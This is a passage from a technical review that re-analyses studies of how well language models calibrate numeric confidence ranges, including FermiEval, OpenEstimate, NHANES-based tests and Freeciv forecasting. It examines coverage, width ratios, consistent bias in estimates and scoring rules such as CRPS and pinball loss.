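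Leban and colleagues classify 72% of the misses as well centered but too narrow, and 27% as having a misplaced estimate. In the well-centered group, the median range would have had to be 2.7 times as wide to reach the truth. This doesn't imply a width ratio of 1/2.7, because the calculation includes only misses. With normal errors, even perfectly calibrated 95% ranges would have to be a median of 1.14 times as wide to reach the truths they miss.

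The 72% figure probably overstates the share of misses due to width alone. Leban and colleagues divide the error by one plus a measure of the effect's size, which makes their test of a good center lenient when effects are small. In one task the true effect was −0.121, and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with a range from −0.048 to 0.013. The estimate was 86% too small, which most people would call a fault in the center. But its relative error by their definition was about 9%, so the miss counts as well centered. All eight leading models made nearly the same error on all three runs, because the noisy measurements had flattened the relationship they were estimating.

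### Does the width follow the requested level?

Asking a model for ranges at several confidence levels helps separate width from center, because a higher level should widen the range without moving its center. If the model's belief follows a normal distribution, its 95% range should be 1.19 times as wide as its 90% range and 1.53 times as wide as its 80% range. A tester can check these ratios without knowing the true answers.

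Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. All three models gave wider ranges at higher levels, but at every level the ranges contained the true value less often than they should have, and the shortfall grew as the level rose.

A growing shortfall is more informative than low coverage at one level. If the centers were right and every range were 0.6 times the correct width, coverage would be 56%, 68% and 76% at the three levels, and the shortfall would shrink from 24 points to 19. If the widths were right and the centers were off by one standard deviation, coverage would be 60%, 74% and 83%, and the shortfall would shrink from 20 points to 12. So neither a constant width ratio nor a constant shift of these sizes explains the growing shortfall, at least if errors are normal.

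The most obvious explanation is that the models widened their ranges too little between 80% and 95%. Another possibility is that some of their errors are very large. If a model is wildly wrong on a quarter of the questions, its coverage will stay below about 75% even if its ranges become 1.53 times as wide. Comparing the widths of the two ranges on each question would distinguish between these explanations.

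Qin and Andriushchenko also report that the interval scores of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 improved at higher confidence levels, which they attribute to the wider ranges. This is hard to interpret, because the penalty for a miss usually doubles between 80% and 90% and again between 90% and 95%. Even a perfect forecaster's expected score would get worse if its errors were normally distributed, going from 3.5 to 4.1 to 4.7 times their standard deviation. An improvement would make more sense if Qin and Andriushchenko applied the same penalty at all three levels.

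The requested level has some effect on these models. When Qin and Andriushchenko left it out of the prompt, coverage fell by about seven points for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

#### Flat coverage in smaller models

When Epstein and colleagues asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for ranges at confidence levels from 90% to 99.8%, the share of ranges that contained the truth stayed roughly constant as the level rose. The 99% ranges contained it only 65% of the time on average. The 500 test questions came from FermiEval, a benchmark the team built from Fermi questions set in Science Olympiad, a school competition. Fermi questions ask for a rough estimate of a quantity few people would know, such as the total weight of all the ants on Earth. Each answer in the benchmark is a whole power of ten.

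For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, coverage was 63% at a nominal 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. The drop from 63% to 59% could be chance, but coverage can't fall if every range only widens. On at least about 20 of the 500 questions, the 95% range must have missed a truth that the 90% range included.

These figures can be converted into width ratios if the centers are right on average and the errors are normal. A range with 63% coverage extends 0.90 standard deviations on either side of its center. A 90% range should extend 1.645, so the width ratio is 0.55. At 95%, the range extends 0.82 standard deviations instead of 1.96, a ratio of 0.42. At 99%, it extends 0.92 instead of 2.576, a ratio of 0.36. The ratio falls because the correct width increases while the model's ranges are about as wide at 99% as at 90%.

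A shift in the centers alone is a poor explanation for this pattern. If the widths were right, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would produce the 63% coverage at the 90% level, but it would also give 74% at 95% and 90% at 99%, far above what Epstein and colleagues measured. To keep coverage flat, the shift would have to grow to 2.2 standard deviations, and there is no obvious reason why asking for more confidence should push the centers further off. The centers may well be biased too, in which case the exact ratios are wrong, but the ranges still failed to widen as they should.

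The answer format explains part of this failure. Both bounds had to be whole powers of ten, so a range from 10^3 to 10^5 couldn't become 19% wider when the confidence level rose from 90% to 95%; the smallest possible increase was 50%. The prompt also told models to make the two bounds equal if a single power of ten had at least the requested probability, and to keep the reply under 256 tokens. Rounding explains less of the failure at 99%, where the range should be 57% wider than at 90%, enough for a full step.

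The assumption of normal errors is also doubtful here. GPT-4o-mini's average interval score at 90% was 27.9, measured in powers of ten. With normal errors and 63% coverage, the ranges would have to span more than eight powers of ten on average to produce that score. Most ranges were probably much narrower, and some answers were wrong by an enormous factor. The score also doubled to 55.6 at 95%, as it would if the bounds had stayed the same while the penalty for misses doubled. With errors like these, widening the ranges by the inverse of the width ratio wouldn't be enough to reach 99% coverage, just as Yaniv and Foster's students needed far more widening than one would expect from their typical errors.

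Epstein and colleagues' own theory is that a model sees only part of its belief at a time and so leaves out the tails.

#### The same ranges can be too wide and too narrow

In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) found the same flat pattern over a wider span of confidence levels. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini for ranges at 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%. The nearly 7,000 questions came from FinQA (company finances), two sets of medical exam questions, and MMLU (exam-style questions on many subjects). They converted multiple-choice questions to ones with a single numeric answer and asked each question five times at each level.

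With the plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini's coverage on the medical questions was 60.4% when it was supposed to be 60%, and 60.3% when it was supposed to be 95%. On MMLU it fell slightly, from 68.9% to 67.1%. It rose only on FinQA, from 17.0% to 21.1%. GPT-3.5-turbo's coverage was slightly lower at 95% than at 60% on all three sets.

The table shows the width ratios that GPT-4o-mini's coverage implies in both studies, again assuming normal errors and centers that are right on average.

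| Questions | Nominal level | Coverage | Implied width ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FermiEval | 90% | 63% | 0.55 |
| FermiEval | 95% | 59% | 0.42 |
| FermiEval | 99% | 64% | 0.36 |
| MMLU | 60% | 69% | 1.20 |
| MMLU | 80% | 68% | 0.78 |
| MMLU | 95% | 67% | 0.50 |
| Medical | 60% | 60% | 1.01 |
| Medical | 80% | 61% | 0.67 |
| Medical | 95% | 60% | 0.43 |
| FinQA | 60% | 17% | 0.26 |
| FinQA | 80% | 18% | 0.18 |
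| FinQA | 95% | 21% | 0.14 |

On MMLU, the implied ranges are 20% too wide at the 60% level and half the correct width at the 95% level. So whether this model looks overprecise depends on which level the tester requests. In a study that used only 60% ranges, the model's medical ranges would have looked almost perfectly calibrated.

Exam questions are a poor test of this, though. If a model can answer with certainty that a human heart has four chambers, 4 to 4 is the right range at every confidence level. If it can answer two-thirds of the questions exactly and has no information about the others, its coverage will be about 67% at every level unless its ranges on those others become very wide. A normal distribution describes such a model's errors poorly. The FinQA results have a different problem. The questions rely on details in a company's financial report, but the prompt template has no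 place for the report.

The prompt, as Bahaj and colleagues print it, also contains a mistake. It defines the lower bound as a number so low that there is only a (100 − c/2)% chance of a smaller answer, where c is the requested level. For a 95% range, that chance is 52.5%, when it should be 2.5%. The prompt then asks for a range that the model is c% sure of, which contradicts this definition. If the models received this text, the contradiction may have weakened the effect of the requested level.

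Bahaj and colleagues put more weight on another result, the correlation between the requested confidence level and the width of the range, which was between −0.01 and 0.012 in every case. They suggest that models either don't understand confidence or can't adjust theirs when told to. But they used raw widths, and the answers in MMLU run from −128 to 9.8 trillion, with the largest making up half the sum of all 1,606. Even if every range were proportional to the true answer and widened with the level exactly as a normally distributed belief requires, the correlation on MMLU would be no higher than about 0.014, because the differences between questions are much larger than the differences between levels. The flat coverage is evidence that these models ignored the level, but the near-zero correlation adds almost nothing to it.

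Both studies used small or old models, and GPT-4o-mini appears in both. GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did widen their ranges when Qin and Andriushchenko raised the confidence level. This suggests that larger, newer models respond better, but differences in the tests' questions and formats may explain some of the improvement.

### Does the width follow difficulty?

A model should also give wider ranges when its estimates are less accurate. To check this, Qin and Andriushchenko plot the width of the ranges against the error of their midpoints, dividing both by the true value so that questions about millions of people and questions about a few goals can be compared. The trend is positive for all eleven models, though its strength varies considerably. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that the models adjust their widths to the difficulty of the question to some degree.

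Some of this trend would appear even if the models made no adjustment, because dividing both figures by the truth can make them rise together, as the previous section showed. Overestimates cause this effect. Underestimates produce a much smaller trend in the opposite direction, because a positive forecast that is too low can't have a relative error above 1.

Using the midpoint as the estimate creates a similar problem. Wide ranges are often skewed upward, which makes their midpoints look inaccurate even when the medians are fine.

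Plotting the log of the ratio between the upper and lower bounds against the log error of the median would avoid both problems. The positive trend might well remain, since it would be surprising if models gave equally wide ranges for every question. But the published plot doesn't show how much of the trend is real.

#### Large numbers

Qin and Andriushchenko also find that coverage falls as the true value gets larger, and they describe a sense of scale as a key bottleneck in forecasting. Most models had coverage above 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10. When it was above 100,000, most were below 65% and several were below 50%.

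Grouping questions by their true answers can make even a perfect forecaster look bad, as in the simulation by Allen and colleagues, but the effect should be much smaller here because the size of the answer is mostly clear from the question. For example, a question about a city's population clearly has a larger answer than one about the goals in a football match. Suppose the true values are centered on 100 with a standard deviation of two powers of ten. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster is typically wrong by a factor of two, its 90% ranges would still contain the truth about 89% of the time when the truth is 100,000. If it is typically wrong by a factor of ten, coverage would be about 85%. Grouping by true answer therefore probably explains only a small part of the fall in coverage, unless the errors are far from normally distributed.

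Small numbers are also easier to cover for reasons that have little to do with calibration. Many are whole numbers, and a range of 2 to 4 contains three of the ten possible answers between 1 and 10. Large numbers are more likely to involve unit mistakes, which are errors in the center that a sensible range wouldn't cover. The fall in coverage could therefore come from the centers, the widths or both.

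#### Better tests of difficulty

How often a model searches for news is a fairer indicator of difficulty, because the model decides this before anyone knows the answer. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest that models search more when a question is harder. In their main test, coverage fell from about 86% on questions with one round of searching to 65% on questions with five. If the centers are right on average, the width ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.57, so the errors grew by a factor of about 1.6 relative to the widths. But these figures combine all the models, and models that search a lot may also give worse ranges.

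Bahaj and colleagues compare range widths across whole sets of questions, dividing each width by the larger bound in absolute value to avoid dividing by the truth. The ranges were widest on FinQA, narrower on the medical questions and narrowest on MMLU, which is also the order from hardest to easiest as judged by coverage. The models therefore seem to give wider ranges on subjects that are harder for them, even though their ranges don't respond to the requested confidence level. The adjustment was still much too small on FinQA, where GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the truth less than a quarter of the time. The measure also barely distinguishes between very wide ranges, since a range of 1 to 100 gets 0.99 and a range of 1 to 10,000 gets 0.9999.

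A less accurate model should also give wider ranges. In the test by Hobor and colleagues, the median error was about 23% of the true value for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 91% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Ranges that matched each model's errors would have contained the true value 95% of the time, but Opus's contained it 43% of the time and Haiku's under 10%. If errors are normal and there is no shift, these figures imply width ratios of 0.29 and 0.06, which differ by a factor of almost five. Since Haiku's errors were about four times as large, the two models must have given ranges of roughly the same relative width. This calculation is rough, partly because Haiku gave no usable answer to a quarter of the questions, but it suggests that Haiku made little allowance for its lower accuracy.

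Leban and colleagues varied the difficulty of their tasks. In the easiest version, the data table contains the relevant variables. In harder versions, several noisy measurements replace some of the important variables, and exact values are available for only a small share of the rows. Coverage was 79% on the clean data (based on only about 70 ranges) and 29% on the noisiest.

The ranges became wider as the data got noisier. Among ranges that contained the truth, the median relative width rose from 0.062 on the second-noisiest data to 0.165 on the noisiest. Among those that missed, it rose from 0.048 to 0.098. But the estimates also became worse. Even under the lenient rule for a good center, 39% of the misses on the noisiest data had a misplaced estimate, compared with none on clean data.

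## Are the centers off in a consistent direction?

If a model's estimates were all too high by a similar amount, a tester could lower every range by that amount without changing the widths. Renda and colleagues found that models tend to overestimate averages from salary, finance and health data. But Hobor and colleagues found that models tend to underestimate health percentages, with a median prediction of 18.0% against a true median of 40.3%. Both teams took health questions from the 2017–2018 round of NHANES, a survey in which the US government interviews and examines a sample of the population.

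### Overestimates of salaries, funding and health

Most of the 178 statistics in *OpenEstimate*, a benchmark by Renda and colleagues, are averages that a model is unlikely to have seen in print. Forty-three are average salaries in job ads from the website Glassdoor, 61 describe companies in the investment database PitchBook, such as their funding, and 74 come from the US health survey NHANES. A few cover a whole dataset, such as the average weight of American adults. The rest cover a subgroup defined by up to three randomly chosen conditions, such as adults over 40 who have diabetes and take medication for depression. Each condition had to move the average by at least 5%, so knowing the overall average isn't enough.

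Six models stated a distribution for each statistic: OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, misread the units, and its average error was orders of magnitude larger than the others'. Renda and colleagues left it out of most of the analysis, where its unit mistakes would have looked like an enormous bias.

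The quartile test described earlier can also show whether the errors have a direction, because it counts the true values in each quarter of the stated distribution. For every model and in all three kinds of data, the lowest quarter contained more than 25% of the true values. On the finance statistics, the highest quarter did too. An excess at one end suggests that the ranges are shifted, while an excess at both ends suggests that they are too narrow. The finance ranges seem to have been both shifted and too narrow.

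Because there are so few statistics, the lowest part would have to contain roughly 36% of the 74 health values, or 40% of the 43 salaries, to differ significantly from 25% at the usual 5% level.

Even that assumes the statistics are independent, which the salaries probably aren't. Glassdoor supplies one overall statistic, the average of the midpoints of the advertised salary ranges, and the other 42 appear to be the same average for subgroups of the ads. If, for instance, the ads were a few years old and a model's estimates reflected more recent salaries, the model might overestimate pay across the dataset by 15%. It would then be too high on most of the 43 statistics, and the significance test would treat each of those as an independent error.

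Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because language models make similar mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models 529 Fermi questions and averaged each model's errors on each question over hundreds of answers. These averages correlated at about 0.65 between pairs of models, with the influence of extreme values limited. So if one model overestimates a quantity, the others probably do too, and five models that all overestimate salaries aren't five separate confirmations.

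#### Why averages of company funding are easy to overestimate

The finance results could partly come from the data. Suppose one company in 100 has raised $1 billion and the rest have raised $1 million each, so the average over all companies is about $11 million. A random group of 50 has a 61% chance of including no company that raised $1 billion, in which case its average is $1 million. Otherwise its average is at least $21 million. A model that answered $11 million with a modest range would be far too high for most groups and far too low for the rest. The true averages would fall most often in the lowest part of the model's distribution and second most often in the highest part, even though $11 million is the right average for companies in general.

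Another result from Renda and colleagues suggests that something like this happened. They compared o4-mini's estimates with the averages of small random samples from the relevant subgroup. On health, the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the average of five people 74% of the time, but closer than the average of 30 people only 38% of the time. On finance, it was closer 51% of the time, whether the sample had five companies or 30. Larger samples normally give better averages, but they help much less when the average depends on a few very large companies that most samples miss.

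For such data, a model should give a wide, skewed range. But it could easily take the prompt's instruction to ignore variation between individuals as a reason to give a narrow range, even though variation between companies makes the average of a small group hard to predict.

### How the errors compared with the stated spread

To check the widths, Renda and colleagues measured the distance from each true value to the mean of the model's distribution, in units of that distribution's standard deviation. For a calibrated normal distribution, 68% of true values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, 80% within 1.28, 95% within two and 99.7% within three.

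On finance, even the best models included 80% of the true values only within two and a half to three of their stated standard deviations. If the errors were normal and the centers weren't shifted, their distributions were only 0.43 to 0.51 times as wide as they should have been. On health, the best models included more than 80% within two standard deviations, and Renda and colleagues describe the models as overconfident there too. On salaries, they found the models underconfident, with distributions that were too wide.

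A shift in the centers makes a model look overconfident on this check. The salary estimates were too high and the models still looked underconfident, so their ranges must have been too wide by more than the check shows. For example, suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, its centers are too high by 1, and it states a standard deviation of 2. The lowest quarter of its distribution would contain 36% of the true values because its centers are too high, and 84% would lie within one stated standard deviation instead of 68% because its ranges are too wide.

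| Data | Overfull parts of the stated distribution | Stated spread | CRPS relative to an estimate from five samples | Spread follows error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries (43) | Lowest | Too wide | 2.4 to 4.6 | Not reliably |
| Company finance (61) | Lowest and highest | Too narrow | 1.0 to 1.1 | Not reliably |
| Health (74) | Lowest | Too narrow | 1.2 to 2.8 | Yes |

The CRPS column, which omits the small Llama model, compares each model with an estimate made from five random records. A score above 1 means the model did worse than that estimate. The models did worst on salaries, where their ranges weren't too narrow. This fits the earlier finding that the CRPS penalizes a misplaced center much more than a wrong spread, though the salary scores also depend on how good an estimate five job ads give.

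The 68% benchmark is wrong for skewed beliefs. The prompt suggests that the logarithm of a lognormal distribution have a standard deviation of at most 1. If a model states a lognormal distribution at that upper limit, 91% of true values should lie within one standard deviation of the mean. No value below the mean can fall outside that range, because lognormal values are positive and the mean minus one standard deviation is negative. Lognormal distributions suit quantities such as company funding, so the finance ranges may have been even narrower than the comparison with a normal distribution suggests.

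#### Does a wider distribution mean a larger error?

The last column of the table is based on rank correlations between stated spread and error. Renda and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is a good indicator of accuracy in the health data, but not necessarily in the other two datasets.

The health correlation may come partly from differences in units. NHANES supplies 14 overall statistics, ranging from average cholesterol, which is close to 200 in American units, to proportions between 0 and 1. If the correlation used raw figures, these differences in size alone could produce it, as with Everest and the United Nations earlier. Salaries are a fairer test because they are all in dollars and much closer in size, and the correlation wasn't reliable for them. But if all 43 salaries are about equally hard to estimate, even perfect widths would hardly correlate with the errors. Answering the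 question requires quantities that have the same units but clearly differ in difficulty.

### Underestimates of health percentages

Hobor and colleagues asked models 100 questions from each of four sources: a survey of the "Big Five" personality traits, NHANES, Glassdoor, and country-level health figures from the NCD-RisC research network. As noted in the previous section, the models' 95% ranges for these 400 statistics contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time.

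Their main evidence of bias is that the median prediction on the NHANES percentages was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. They call this a "strong anchoring bias toward low values" and suggest that models fall back on low figures when uncertain about health. The gap is too large to dismiss, but a difference between medians isn't the same as a typical signed error, and this one pools all the models.

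The other evidence is a comparison with a forecaster who answers 50% to every question. The models came closer to the truth than this forecaster on 97.5% of conditions with a true value below 20%, but on only 57.8% of those above 50%. Most of this difference follows from the choice of 50%. If the true value is 10%, any answer from 0% up to 50% is closer than the forecaster's, but if it is 60%, only answers between 50% and 70% are. Someone who knew nothing about health and always answered 18% would beat the forecaster on every condition below 20% and lose on every condition above 50%.

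The same arithmetic is a reason to doubt that models simply default to low figures. To beat a guess of 50% when the true figure is above 50%, a model has to answer above 50%, so the models must have done this on at least 57.8% of the common conditions. A fairer test would compare conditions below 20% with those above 80%, where a guess of 50% is equally bad. Grouping by true answer would still make an unbiased forecaster look biased toward the middle, but by similar amounts at both ends.

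The fixed guess of 50% also distorts comparisons between subjects. Models beat it on 88.9% of personality questions and 60.9% of NHANES questions, and Hobor and colleagues take this as a sign that models have less knowledge of specialized health data. But a typical correct answer on NHANES, 40.3%, is only about 10 points from 50%, so a model's answer has to fall between 30.6% and 50% to be closer. On personality questions, the percentage of people who are "extremely high" in some trait is probably small, so almost any sensible answer would beat 50%.

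Some of the health predictions may also seem too low because the benchmark's answer covers a narrower group than its question. NHANES asks some questions only of people who said yes to an earlier one. For instance, it asks whether people smoke now only if they have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. The share of those people who smoke now is much higher than the share of all Americans who do. If a benchmark question asked about "Americans" but gave the first figure as the truth, a model that predicted the second would seem far too low. Reading the questions with the largest errors would show whether this happened.

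#### Could unit mistakes explain the largest errors?

The median error was about 91% of the true value for Claude Haiku 4.5 and between 80% and 89% for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 39% for OpenAI's older GPT-4.1. A model that wrote 0.40 when the question called for 40% would make an error of 99%.

But a relative error that large is easy to get when the true value is small. If 2.0% of people are extremely conscientious and a model answers 3.8%, it is off by less than two percentage points, but that is 90% of the true value. Many of the personality questions could produce errors like this.

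Recalibration results from Hobor and colleagues also count against frequent unit mistakes. For each combination of model, reasoning setting and data source, they set aside about 30 questions and divided each error by the width of the stated range. With that many questions, their formula selects the largest ratio, which was typically between 2 and 5. If a model had answered 0.40, with a range of 0.35 to 0.45, when the truth was 40, the ratio would have been 396, so even one such mistake among the 30 would have been obvious.

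If errors were normally distributed, a model with Claude Opus 4.5's coverage would have a ratio of about 2.0 and one with GPT-5.2's coverage would have a ratio of about 4.5, which is enough to explain the reported figures. Haiku's coverage would imply a ratio of about 9.5, which is outside the typical range. So unit mistakes could still matter for Haiku and other models with very large errors, but they probably don't explain the results as a whole.

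#### Better centers or wider ranges?

We inferred in the previous section that Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 gave ranges of roughly the same relative width. Opus's coverage was 42.6% and Haiku's was 9.5%, mainly because Opus's centers were more accurate. If errors are normal with no shift, Haiku's ranges extend 0.12 standard deviations of its errors on either side of its centers. Opus's errors are about a quarter as large. Reducing Haiku's errors to that size without changing its ranges would raise the 0.12 to 0.47 and its coverage to 36%. Making the ranges about 19% wider would account for the remaining 6 or 7 points.

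GPT-5.2 fits the same pattern. Its median error averages about 49% over its three reasoning settings. If its ranges had the same relative width as Opus's, they should cover the truth 21% of the time, and they actually covered it 20.0% of the time. These three models seem to give ranges of similar relative width regardless of how accurate their answers are.

This calculation treats all of the errors as random scatter. If Haiku's centers were consistently too low, that shift would account for part of its missing coverage, and widening its ranges to match Opus's would help even less. Each model's average signed error would show whether its centers are off in a consistent direction. The comparison also leaves out the quarter of questions that Haiku gave no usable answer to. Hobor and colleagues say that most unusable replies asked for clarification or more information, so those questions may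 have been harder.

### Is there any general bias?

The health results point in opposite directions even though they come from the same survey, so we can't say that models are biased in one direction, even on health. The *OpenEstimate* health questions include many averages of measurements such as weight and cholesterol, while the underestimates that Hobor and colleagues found concern percentages of people. A correction learned on one set of questions could easily make estimates on the other worse.

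The 529 Fermi questions that Fortuna and Bertalanič used cover a much wider variety of quantities, with answers from 10^−29 to 10^90. All 15 models they tested gave estimates that were too high on average, and the bias was statistically significant for ten of them. It was concentrated in the less accurate models. The median estimates of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were too high by a factor of about 30. For the two most accurate models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the median error was almost exactly zero. All the models were fairly small, and none could use extended reasoning, so the result may not apply to the strongest current models.

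The shift was also small compared with the scatter. For six models that answered under two versions of the prompt, the average estimate was too high by 0.88 powers of ten with one version and 0.55 with the other, with errors capped at five powers of ten. Across the 15 models, the average error varied from question to question with a standard deviation of about 2.6 powers of ten, so the shift is 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. By the coverage formula, a shift of that size would lower the coverage of correctly sized 90% ranges by less than two percentage points, so it couldn't explain coverage of 65%.

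#### Small numbers too high, large numbers too low?

All 15 models overestimated when the true answer was below a million and underestimated when it was above a billion. Fortuna and Bertalanič call this compression toward a central size, as if the models avoided extreme answers. But they grouped the questions by true answer, which makes any uncertain forecaster's estimates look compressed.

Another of their results suggests that the estimates weren't cautious enough. They fitted a line that predicts the logarithm of the true answer from the logarithm of the model's estimate, and its slope was below the ideal value of 1. This means the most extreme estimates should be closer to the middle. If the estimates were already too close to the middle, the slope would be above 1. For example, if the slope were 0.8 and the line predicted a true value of one million for an estimate of one million, it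 would predict about 10^10 for an estimate of 10^11. So when a model gives a very large number, the true value is usually smaller, even though the models underestimate the quantities that really are very large.

On questions held out from the fit, correcting the estimates with this line reduced the typical model's average error by only 2.7%. The largest reduction for any model was 11.8%. The correction removed the overall bias but left the errors specific to each question as large as before. A tester who knows only the estimate can't tell which answers to raise and which to lower.

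Narrower groups of questions can show a clearer direction. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, with true answers from 13 to 382, all 14 models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested guessed too high. Fifteen similar questions are too few to establish much about how models estimate such counts, and because the models share errors, they provide less evidence than 14 independent models would. Still, a single adjustment could correct this kind of bias.

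#### Counting species of birds

A small 2026 benchmark shows how a consistent error can come from the way a quantity is defined. *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked six OpenAI and Anthropic models for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the number of members in groups of birds. The correct counts came from the IOC World Bird List, which ornithologists revise as they split or merge species. Each model answered 54 questions in separate sessions so that it couldn't adjust one answer to agree with another.

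Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had the smallest average errors. Opus had the best CRPS overall and on disputed groups such as *Accipiter*, a genus of hawks, while Sonnet 5 had the best CRPS on undisputed groups. The CRPS mostly reflects the centers, so Opus's scores are only weak evidence that it allows better for uncertainty. The post also estimates that it would take more than 3,000 questions to tell these two models apart, so their order could easily be due to chance.

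The weaker models consistently guessed too low for some groups that include extinct species. The bird list counts those species, so a model that counted only living birds would be too low every time. The author checked for this by asking about a group that is entirely extinct, and the answers weren't zero, which makes a complete misunderstanding unlikely. But a model could still include extinct species when the whole group is extinct and leave them out when most of its members are alive. Saying in the prompt that extinct species count would test this. If the low guesses disappeared, the question's wording would have caused the errors in the centers, and changing the widths would have been the wrong correction.

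## Can one end of the range fail while the other holds?

Suppose a model forecasts next month's cases of a disease with a 10th percentile of 80, a median of 100 and a 90th percentile of 200, when the right values are 80, 100 and 130. Only the upper bound is wrong, but a tester who measures center and width will report a correct center and an 80% range 2.4 times as wide as it should be. Shrinking the range around its median by that factor gives 92 to 142, so both bounds are now too high.

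A lopsided range can be correct. If an outbreak might either fade or triple, a forecast should leave more room above the median than below it. Taking logarithms removes some of this asymmetry but doesn't correct an error at one end.

To find such an error, a tester can check each quantile separately. One check is the share of true values below it, which should be 90% for the 90th percentile. Another is the pinball loss, which at the 90th percentile weights each unit the bound is too low nine times as heavily as each unit it is too high. The two checks can give different results because the share counts every true value above the bound equally, while the loss grows with the value's distance from the bound.

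### More capable models, worse upper bounds

Merrill and colleagues scored quantiles this way in May 2026, using Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-run civilizations compete. A model received a report on a game at turn 60, including the history of each civilization's treasury, territory and population. For quantities such as the treasury at seven later turns, from 90 to 270, it then gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. There were about 330 questions for each of the seven turns.

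Merrill and colleagues tested up to 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. They averaged each model's CRPS and compared the resulting ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI estimates from many public benchmarks. A positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better.

The correlation between model capability and forecast accuracy was +0.67 at the shortest horizon, 30 turns ahead. At the longest, 210 turns ahead, it was −0.42, so the more capable models tended to forecast worse. When forecasts were scored only by pinball loss at the 90th percentile, the correlation fell from +0.78 to −0.57 between those horizons, while at the 10th percentile it stayed flat.

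The long-horizon correlation strengthened to −0.68 when Merrill and colleagues kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release families, so near-duplicate models don't explain it. The result varies by quantity, though. More capable models did worse on treasury (−0.46) and territory (−0.36), with little relationship for population (−0.12) and city counts (−0.10). They did slightly better on technologies (+0.22), which a civilization can't lose, and on overall score (+0.12). Treasuries are especially prone to collapse, dropping more than 40% from their peak in 91% of the games. Without the treasury questions, the correlation at the longest horizon was −0.26, which could easily be due to chance with 28 models.

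### Exponential growth and straight lines

Merrill and colleagues suspected that the problem arises when growth accelerates and then stops. To test this, they simulated 50 epidemics and gave the models the first 60 days of each as an unlabeled list of numbers. In each simulation, an intervention after day 60 cut transmission by 30% to 70%. More capable models forecast these series worse, with a correlation of −0.62. On series that grew in a straight line and then crashed similarly, more capable models forecast better, with a correlation of +0.61.

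The straight-line series could have been easier because they resumed their old trend after the crash, so a model that ignored the possibility of a crash would eventually be right again. Merrill and colleagues therefore also tried a permanent drop, and the correlation was still positive, at +0.70. The paper is inconsistent about the original control, reporting a correlation of +0.52 in one appendix and a null relationship in another, but more capable models don't do worse in any of these versions.

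So a crash alone doesn't produce the reversal. Merrill and colleagues argue that more capable models are better at recognizing accelerating growth and therefore predict more confidently that it will continue, a mistake a model can't make if it doesn't detect the acceleration.

Wrongly assuming that a trend will continue also produces much larger errors when growth is exponential. If cases rise 10% a day, continuing the trend for 210 days multiplies them by about 490 million. A series that has risen by 10 a day for 60 days, to 600, reaches only 2,700 over the same period. Even if every model extrapolated both kinds of series with equal confidence, only the exponential ones could produce enormous errors. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of greater confidence in growth from the effect of larger errors when that growth doesn't continue.

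### Measles, house prices and hyperinflation

The same pattern appeared in four kinds of real data. The table shows the correlation between capability and CRPS at long horizons, and how it changed when the prompt named the kind of data.

| Data | Series | Correlation | After naming the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | 50 | −0.62 | Weaker |
| COVID-19 cases by country | 60 | −0.51 | Reversal disappeared |
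| US measles cases by state and season | 1,339 | −0.41 | Weaker |
| House prices by metropolitan area | 19 | Negative, but imprecise | Weaker |
| Prices during hyperinflation | 12 | Negative, but imprecise | No improvement |

For influenza, Merrill and colleagues found no relationship, but with fewer than 30 models, they could easily have missed a true correlation of −0.3.

The COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series were chosen because growth had already reversed in them, so they can be used to check whether the failure can happen, but not to estimate how often it does. Selecting series by outcome makes even an ideal forecaster look biased, and here its forecasts would look too high.

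The measles data are better in this respect. They cover 35 seasons from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine, and Merrill and colleagues didn't select them for a dramatic reversal. But the selection still used hindsight. Lee and colleagues, who use the same data in their November 2026 paper, point out that the task includes only sufficiently large outbreaks and uses the complete season to place each forecast before the peak. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known that the peak was still to come. This selection makes upper bounds look too low, at least until the peak, because cases are certain to rise after the forecast.

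### Why yes-or-no questions reverse the result

The game also had yes-or-no questions, such as whether a civilization would have more than 25 cities by a certain turn. More capable models did better on these, with a correlation of +0.45. The usual measure for such questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no).

The questions don't explain the difference. Merrill and colleagues took the four quantities that often fall and used the stated quantiles to calculate each forecast's implied probability that the outcome would exceed a threshold, set at the median outcome. Scoring these probabilities gave a correlation of +0.50, while scoring the same forecasts by CRPS gave −0.51.

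The Brier score can't exceed 1, however far off the forecast is. Suppose the threshold is 300, the outcome is 100 and a model's 90th percentile is one million. The score penalizes the model for giving too much probability to values above 300, but the penalty would be the same if the model's 90th percentile were 3,000 and it gave those values the same probability.

The CRPS has no such limit. It equals the Brier score added up over every possible threshold, including those between 100 and one million. At each threshold in that range, the model gave at least a 10% chance that the outcome would be higher, which adds at least 0.01 to the score. Across the roughly one million thresholds in that range, that comes to about 10,000.

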